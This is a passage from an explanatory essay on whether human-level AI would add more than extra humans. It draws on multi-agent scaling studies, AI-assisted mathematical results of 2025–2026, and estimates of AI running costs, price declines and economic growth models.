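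Speed works differently. If every copy thinks s times as fast, the whole group does s years of its work in one year, so its output becomes s × N^λ. A million copies at human speed and a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed do the same total amount of thinking, but the smaller and faster group wastes less of it:

| λ | A million copies at human speed | A thousand copies at 1,000 times human speed |
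|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 178,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 5,600 |

An owner who could choose freely would therefore prefer faster copies to more copies. In practice, chips limit how fast one copy can run, and neither column accounts for experiments that would still take as long as they do now.

The table also shows that λ would have to be close to zero to support George3d6's inference that artificial minds will add little because extra human minds seem to add little. Even at a very pessimistic λ of 0.25, a million copies would do as much as 32 workers whose work never overlapped. That is a small gain from so many copies, but it could be valuable to a laboratory with a problem that only a handful of people can work on.

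### Would ten times as many people discover more?

Nobody can measure λ for human-level AI yet, but human history offers some evidence about whether larger populations discover more. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so technology advances faster when there are more people. Before modern times, better technology mostly meant that the land could feed more people. Kremer's model therefore predicts that large populations grow faster than small ones, and over most of history they did.

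Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By about 1500, after some ten thousand years apart, the regions ranked the same in technology as in population, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases can't prove much, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. But the evidence suggests that extra people lead to appreciably more discoveries.

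Simultaneous discoveries seem to suggest the opposite. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 of them, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. If someone else was about to make the same discovery, losing one discoverer would have made little difference.

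In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared this to a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. The last two numbers are close to Merton's. With the same thousand apples, a hundred men would find about 95 different ones, and a thousand men would find 632, which is 6.6 times as many. Ten thousand men would find practically all of them, but that is only 1.6 times as many as a thousand men find. As the tree becomes crowded, λ in the formula falls from about 0.8 for the first tenfold increase in men to about 0.2 for the second.

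So George3d6 could be nearly right about a crowded field over a short period. But picking apples also makes new ones grow, because discoveries raise new questions, and ten thousand men would clear the tree sooner. The blindfolds matter as well. Rival scientists often don't know what the others are working on, whereas one owner can assign a different apple to each copy. (If the copies chose for themselves, they might all reach for the same one.)

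The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. They estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

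Even so, chips improved about a millionfold over those four decades, and would have improved much more slowly without the extra researchers. Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder each new advance is than the ones before it, whereas λ concerns how much people working at the same time get in one another's way. Both effects reduce what each researcher achieves, but only the second gets worse when an owner starts more copies.

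An 18-fold increase in the number of human researchers took decades of schooling and recruitment. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, better algorithms and more investment together increase the effective supply of computation about tenfold a year. At that rate, there would be enough computation to run 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little over a year. A company willing to interrupt other work could start them within hours. They would still face increasingly hard problems and need laboratories for any question that thinking alone can't settle.

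George3d6's remark that few people want a higher birth rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about one person in a thousand is a researcher, so raising the birth rate is a very slow and uncertain way to get more of them, and ten times as many people would also need ten times as much food and housing. Copies of a trained AI avoid the delay and uncertainty, and they don't need food or housing.

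### What teams of AI agents have achieved

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test these ideas on real agents, with widely varying results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.63 on average, 81% higher than the single-agent score of 0.35. On a planning game about crafting objects, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams scored 0.3% lower.

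The transcripts suggest why. In the financial task, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations. In the game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

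Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, likewise found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. However, both studies gave the team and the single agent the same total computation. That is the right test for someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it is less useful for judging the value of extra copies, since an owner who starts a thousand copies adds computation instead of dividing a fixed amount.

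Adding agents can lower performance even when each brings its own computation. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance typically rose at first and then fell as a team grew. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of teams running the model Llama-3.1-70B dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight. The number of tokens they used also grew with the square of the number of agents. The formula N^λ can describe such a drop in accuracy only if λ is negative.

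Poor organisation can waste most of a team's capacity. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at the software company Cursor in which agents of equal status chose tasks from a shared file and locked it while they used it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, which corresponds to a λ between 0.23 and 0.37. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided them into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who completed them. Hundreds of agents organised this way worked on a web browser for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

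In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes asking 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They made good progress while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But when they tried to compile Linux, an operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used an existing compiler for most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler for a random selection, so that each agent met different bugs. Dividing the work this way let the agents make progress in parallel again without being any more capable. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced a working compiler of 100,000 lines, although its output ran slowly. Carlini also stresses that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents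 would have solved the wrong problem.

Agents that communicate can outperform the same number working separately. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Four agents working together also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits. The best program from four separate agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

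Arithmetic shows how sharing can have such a large effect. Suppose a problem has three steps and each copy has a 10% chance of getting past each one in the time available. A copy working alone has one chance in a thousand of finishing, and the chance that at least one of a hundred separate copies finishes is 9.5%. If the first copy to complete a step tells the others, the team fails at that step only when all hundred copies fail, so its chance of completing all three is over 99.9%. This may be how teams in the study reliably solved a task that no single agent could. The benefit depends on recognising progress, and Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when progress has no clear measure or too little computation is available.

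The largest teams have worked on mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. In September, Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that around 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow within 88 hours. That much work would have taken one agent a century, and TechSpot put its cost at probably millions of dollars. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The task did not need that many, since dozens of agents with more specialised tools had already done it by September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis in a day and a half with only about 60 subordinate agents.

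It is harder to say whether large numbers of agents produce new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. They were good at finding mistakes when they could run the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But the agents as a whole produced few new ideas. Two-thirds of them ran on models from one family, and most of their experiments were on small language models, so a more varied group with a wider choice of subjects might have done better. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic new capabilities. Even if that is right, a team that only checks, tests and connects existing ideas could finish in weeks what would take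 one person a working lifetime.

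## Discoveries by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have made enough discoveries to test step 3 of the equivalence argument, the claim that a human-level AI discovers nothing humans could not. Since 2025 they have found many results that people had sought for decades, most of them in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. He then compared how many fell between 1975 and 2025 with how many have fallen since May 2026, either to AI or to people who relied heavily on it:

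| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

That makes 95 of the top 300 in about six months, which would have taken more than 25 years at the old pace. AI's successes don't seem to be confined to one kind of problem either. Explicit counterexamples, which some mathematicians suspected were AI's speciality, make up a fifth of its results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. But the totals don't show whether AI succeeded through speed, number of attempts, breadth of knowledge or better ideas, and the reason differs from case to case.

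### A five-page counterexample

When a globe spins, every point inside it moves except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that a transformation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that physicists use for quantum mechanics. It is the question of whether every linear transformation of that space has an invariant subspace, provided the transformation can't stretch anything by more than some fixed factor.

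The problem was at least 70 years old. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith published a positive answer for one class of transformations in 1954. By the end of the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces, but nobody had built one in Hilbert space. In 2023, Enflo posted a manuscript arguing that the answer was yes in Hilbert space.

Human-level AI would not be limited to what humans can do. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that an internal version of its model Claude had found. The proof is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). People contributed little to it. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace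 problem* (2026). The auditors rebuilt the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and three separate checkers accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, and not one of the spaces where Enflo and Read had already found counterexamples.

The proof is so short that limited memory or stamina can't explain why people missed it. Claude may have had a better idea than any of the specialists, or it may have tried so many constructions that one of them worked. The proof would read the same in either case, so we can't tell from it which happened.

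### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates that total by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that it links the primes to the zeta function,

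ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which Riemann extended to complex values of s. Apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis puts every zero of this function on the line where the real part of s is ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it, made with Claude, 167 years after Riemann's conjecture. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is to show that a certain sum over the primes stays below a ceiling throughout long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would push the sum above that ceiling somewhere, so there can't be one. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there can't be one to the left either.

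Alpöge contributed a great deal. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and he chose the approach, adapting a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account, in which he guided Claude to the right analogy and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Stepanov's method depends on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

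His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. The Lean version has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Claude averaged more than 400,000 lines a day if it spent all six weeks writing this version.

Breadth of knowledge also mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge admits he has not mastered much of one of the areas it relies on. He might have found a colleague who knew that area, but he was unlikely to find one who knew all of them and had six weeks free.

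Claude had failed at the same problem a few months earlier. In August Anthropic described a new result that came out of a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called it significant progress on a related question about primes, but not on the hypothesis itself. Between August and November Claude gained OpenAI's result and Alpöge's guidance on this approach, and Anthropic may also have improved the model. We can't tell how much each contributed, and nobody has tried the same proof without Alpöge.

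### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians accepted the proof before any of them understood it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof.

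These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Maksym Radziwill of New York University complained to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics aims to answer the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

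Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version of the proof at 60,000 pages, which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day. Alpöge had first given the length as more than 250,000 pages, but later called that a joke.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version that shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the shorter proof through six checkers, and all accepted it. He is also writing an explanation for human readers with help from three AI models. His 265-page draft still takes the central estimate from the Lean code and reduces it to thirteen statements that the draft doesn't prove.

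### Many attempts and existing plans

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest example of what repeated attempts can do. Its language models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. People choose the problem and write the scoring program.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which anyone can check with algebra, works for complex numbers and was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than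 50 other mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

No single suggestion in this process has to be brilliant, because the scoring program discards the bad ones. This fits the equivalence argument, since a patient person could in principle have made and tested the same changes, though it would have taken far too long. Within weeks of the answer becoming public, three mathematicians caught up, publishing a 48-step method that doesn't need complex numbers.

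The Navier–Stokes problem required far more computation. The problem is whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. Jean Leray studied it in 1934, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven problems with million-dollar prizes. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents had shown within 88 hours that a breakdown is possible.

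Binder estimates that the computation cost about $2.7 million. For nine more typical problems with usable data, he puts the average cost at about $110, and he assumes that a person would need at least 0.37 years of full-time research to solve one. That would cost at least $37,000 at a salary of $100,000 a year. The saving is less obvious for Navier–Stokes, because $2.7 million would pay a mathematician at that salary for 27 years. People had certainly spent more than 27 years on the problem in total, but most of that effort also produced other mathematics. OpenAI's clearest advantage was getting an answer in four days.

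In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, again with heavy use of AI, proved a stronger version in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Tao writes that their proof follows one of the routes that experts had expected to work, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. People already had this strategy, but nobody had carried it out. This is good evidence that an AI can make a famous discovery without a new overall idea, though carrying out a plan may still take many small new ideas.

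It is hard to divide the credit between people and machines. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, report that OpenAI's announcement set off a debate about this, and quote Buckmaster calling it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. The checking was also less straightforward than for the Riemann hypothesis. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The computer check therefore supports the theorem but not the written proof.

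### An answer that most experts thought impossible

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n × log n. For a million measurements, it needs about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Most experts came to believe that no faster method was possible.

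In October 2026 OpenAI's models found a faster method, which takes n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps for n measurements (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). For a million measurements, ignoring constant factors, it would save much less than one step out of 20 million, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. The result mattered because it showed that n × log n was not the limit. On 24 November OpenAI found the true limit for the standard type of method, about n × √(log n), with a machine-checked proof. For a million measurements, that would be about 4.5 million steps, again ignoring constant factors.

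OpenAI's October release contained 372 papers, and Torres notes that most of the results each came from a single prompt. People therefore contributed very little to most of them beyond choosing the questions and producing the mathematics that the models had learned from. The Fourier result looks more like a new idea than the Navier–Stokes one, because it went against what experts expected. But the low cost of each attempt may also have helped produce it. A mathematician would hesitate to spend years looking for something that colleagues think doesn't exist, whereas a company that can try a problem for a few hundred dollars can afford to fail repeatedly.

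### Work that people already knew how to do

AI has also finished large software projects that required no discovery. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. The best-known example, the verification of the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years.

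If each library had taken people even a twentieth of that effort, the whole set would have taken them 123 person-years. But Claude's proofs are often much narrower than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does everything its specification requires. For example, one set of Claude's proofs shows that simple test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The seL4 team also had to develop many of its methods, using the tools of the 2000s, whereas Claude could use everything researchers had learned since.

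Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, described another such project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A programmer who translated 500 lines every working day would need more than four years for the same work.

This comparison also overstates the AI's advantage, because a company in a hurry would have used a team. Translating a program is also easier than writing one from scratch, because the old version shows what the new one should do at every point. But a large team would have needed time to learn the code and divide the work. Any of Bun's programmers could have done any part of the job, so the AI's advantage here was almost entirely speed and parallel work.

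### Were these results within human reach?

A defender of the equivalence argument can say that all of these discoveries were within human reach, even though AI made them first. People can read the five-page counterexample, and they improved AlphaEvolve's method within weeks. Experts had foreseen the route to the November result on Navier–Stokes. Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them.

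The 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most difficult case for the view that human-level AI could do only what humans can do, because at present nobody can follow all of it. But mathematicians count the classification of finite simple groups as a human achievement, even though its proof runs to roughly 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors and hardly anyone has read it all. If "human" means the whole species with unlimited time, a 60,000-page proof is within reach as well, and this one will probably end up much shorter.

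The critic replies that people had not found these results in decades of trying, and that following a proof is much easier than finding one. The defender might answer that someone was about to find each result. That briefly looked possible for the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. If the draft had been right, Claude might have brought the result forward by only about a year, the time Vakil had hoped Masullo would spend polishing it. But within about eight hours readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft, and Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

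Forecasts don't give a clear answer either. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Claude might therefore have brought the proof forward by nine years or more, but the forecasters probably allowed for help from AI, so people working alone might have needed much longer.

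Binder's figures support the critic's argument better than any single case does. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians resolved about three or four of the top 300 problems a year. At that rate they would have resolved about two in the last six months, not 95. So even if a human proof was imminent for one or two of these problems, it can't have been for most of them. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved each year has an even chance of remaining open for another 69 years. AI has therefore brought a typical result forward by roughly that long, provided that people would have continued at their old pace and that AI didn't mainly solve the easier problems at each rank.

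### What these systems show about a human-level one

None of these systems is human-level in the sense of exactly matching human abilities. They find proofs that the best specialists had missed, but are weaker at other parts of the same job. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) finds that AI can do in minutes what used to take hours, but is still "pretty bad" at some other steps in doing mathematics. A defender of the view that human-level AI could do nothing beyond human ability can therefore set aside the most impressive results, because discoveries by a system that is superhuman at mathematics don't show what a system that exactly matched humans could discover.

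That reply is correct. But AI systems are already far better than people at finding proofs, even though none is yet at least human-level at nearly everything. This makes it even less likely that the first AGI will exactly match human abilities.

The less spectacular results are more informative about an exact match, because they didn't require abilities that people lack. A machine with the skills of one good programmer could probably have translated Bun in 11 days if it ran fast enough or in enough copies. The same may be true of the Navier–Stokes proof, if an ordinary specialist could have done the small steps in the experts' plan. It is much less clear that copies of an ordinary specialist would have found the five-page counterexample. Human specialists failed to find it in many attempts over 70 years, but Claude may have needed even more attempts.

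## What the first AGI would be worth to the economy

The first AGI's value to the economy would depend partly on its price. An employer can already hire a person, so a machine that does the same work at the same speed is worth using only if it costs less.

Suppose an hour of work is worth $50 to employers, and running one copy of the AI costs $5 an hour. Each hour then brings a gain of $45. Seven million copies, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers GPT-5 could supply, would bring a gain of $630 billion a year if each worked 2,000 hours. That is about half a percent of world output. If the AI cost $51 an hour, nobody would use it for this work, however many copies the chips could run. (The calculation assumes that the work stays worth $50 an hour. Seven million new workers in a few occupations would probably push that down.)

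### Why the first system might be expensive

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explained how the first human-level systems could cost more than human labour. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more training compute, which they pay for once. If that had continued, the first human-level AI would probably have been much cheaper than a person. Its owner could have sold its work at a large profit and used the money to rent chips for more copies.

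In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that did better on hard problems when it reasoned for longer before answering. The developer or customer has to pay for that reasoning each time the model answers. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A laboratory that can't afford a training run 25 times larger could therefore get a similar improvement by using a hundred times as much inference compute. But the chips that would have run a million copies could then run only 10,000, so the new model could do only 1% as many tasks at first. Its running cost could also rise by up to a hundredfold, from $5 an hour to $500 in the example above.

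A revised version of the essay, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that the same chips might instead run just as many copies, each a hundred times slower. A copy that would have worked at fifty times human speed would then work at half human speed. Both options produce the same total work each day, but slow copies would be worse for any project with a long chain of steps.

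The argument applies especially to the first AGI, because someone willing to spend heavily on inference can reach human level before anyone can do it cheaply. Ord therefore thinks there may be a period when researchers can study human-level AI, and political leaders can see it demonstrated, before it transforms society. During that period the equivalence argument would be about right for ordinary jobs, because hiring a person would be cheaper than running the AI.

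It would be less accurate for extraordinary jobs. An owner can choose how much inference compute to spend on each task, and Ord imagines spending a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem. Few employers would pay $5,000 an hour for bookkeeping, but OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow probably cost millions of dollars, and the company thought it was worth the money.

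### What AI agents cost per hour of human work

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for signs that this was already happening. He used data from METR, which measures the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long each task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by the length of the task to get an hourly rate to compare with a human engineer's $120.

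At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour for tasks of two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it failed half the time. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and could be several times too high.

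*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, a reply on LessWrong, uses METR's data to reach a very different figure. It finds that models complete tasks at their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models improved. At the hourly rate Ord uses for an engineer, 3% would be $3.60. Ord's figures are instead based on the spending limit per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon. That limit has to cover the most expensive tasks, including some that take people much longer than the horizon, so dividing it by the horizon overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful attempts at tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

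The reply is more convincing about what these tasks cost, because it uses the amount spent on each one. It is less informative about the cost of a whole job, since METR's tasks are tidier than most work and models tend to succeed on the cheaper ones. Even according to the reply, the first AIs with human-level intelligence may cost more than human labour, though cheap ones should follow soon afterwards. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how long human-level AI would stay more expensive than human labour.

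### How quickly the price could fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

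Suppose the first human-level AI costs $5,000 an hour and its price falls at that rate. It reaches $50 after t years, where

5,000/13ᵗ = 50.

Solving 13ᵗ = 100 gives t ≈ 1.8 years, so an employer who found the machine far too expensive in January 2030 might find it competitive by the end of 2031.

Other methods give slower falls. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares models' list prices after adjusting for capability, speed and other features, and finds a fall of 71% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, makes a similar adjustment and, in a version from September 2026, finds that prices fall by about half each year. If each rate stayed constant, the wait would vary a good deal:

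| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time from $5,000 to $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, when a model has just reached the score | 75-fold | 1.1 years |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| Genewein and colleagues | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | 3.7 years |
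| Zhu | 2.1-fold | 6.3 years |

Prices have fallen fastest just after a model first reaches a score, but the top row still may not fit the first AGI. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall quickly then because companies briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up. The only company with an AGI would have no such competitors, so it could keep the price high for as long as its lead lasted, even if its own costs were falling.

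The price of any one model also changes little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks models that stay on the market from one week to the next, and finds that their prices fall by only 14% a year, or rise by about 11% if heavily used models count for more. Almost all of the large fall comes from new models that offer the same capability for less. So the $5,000 machine might stay near $5,000 until somebody built a cheaper one that could do everything it could.

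That may be much harder than matching a benchmark score. A small model can do as well as a large one on multiple-choice science questions and still be worse at running a project. Even among benchmarks, prices fall at very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10- and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which the cost of solving problems from a mathematics competition fell only about threefold.

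Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling. Tokens became cheaper, but reasoning models used more of them, at least enough to cancel the savings. Buyers may be getting better work, so the price of the same task may still have fallen, but people who use the latest models shouldn't expect their bills to shrink 13-fold. Zhu's index for tokens also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by two-thirds.

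A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of reaching a benchmark score leaves out retries, checking and the person who approves the result. These can be a large part of the cost of finished work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 its staff gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own jobs. None of the models met the standard the staff set for an employee, so the low cost of answering exam questions doesn't yet mean that AI can do an employee's job at low cost.

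The evidence still suggests that AGI is unlikely to stay expensive for long. Even at Zhu's rate, the price of a $5,000 machine would fall to $50 in a little over six years. The drop could take longer if the owner had no competitors, or if demand for chips kept exceeding supply.

### Workers that money can make

Once human-level AI costs less than people, the question is what a large amount of extra labour would do. George3d6 thought that ten times as many humans would not make the world much better off. A standard textbook formula for output helps to explain why that could be true of people and false of AI:

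Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If the number of people doubles and capital stays the same, output rises by 59%, but output per person falls by about a fifth because people share the same machines. If capital doubles instead, output rises by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to use it all. If both double, output doubles. A country can double its capital by saving, but it can't buy more people, so each additional investment adds less output than the one before.

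If a chip can do a worker's job, an economy can use its savings to buy more chips, increasing labour as well as capital. If both double, output doubles while the number of people stays the same, so income per person can double too.

The number of AI workers would grow faster the sooner each one earned enough to buy another. Suppose the chips for one AI worker cost $40,000, and the worker earns $40,000 a year after running costs. An owner who started with a thousand workers and reinvested everything would have about a million after ten years. If each worker earned only $4,000 a year and its chips wore out after five, it would earn $20,000 in total, half the cost of replacing it. Ord's argument about running costs therefore applies to growth as well as to the first sales. Earnings per worker would also fall as AI workers became more common, unless the rest of the economy grew with them.

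### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this process could end. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. In the model, people or computers can do each kind of work, and the amount done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computation, and α is how much computation it takes to replace one unit of human labour. Before AGI, α is infinite for some kinds of work, meaning that no amount of computation will do. Restrepo defines AGI as the point where α is finite for everything. A machine could qualify and still be far too expensive to use.

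Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, moving goods or doing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics.

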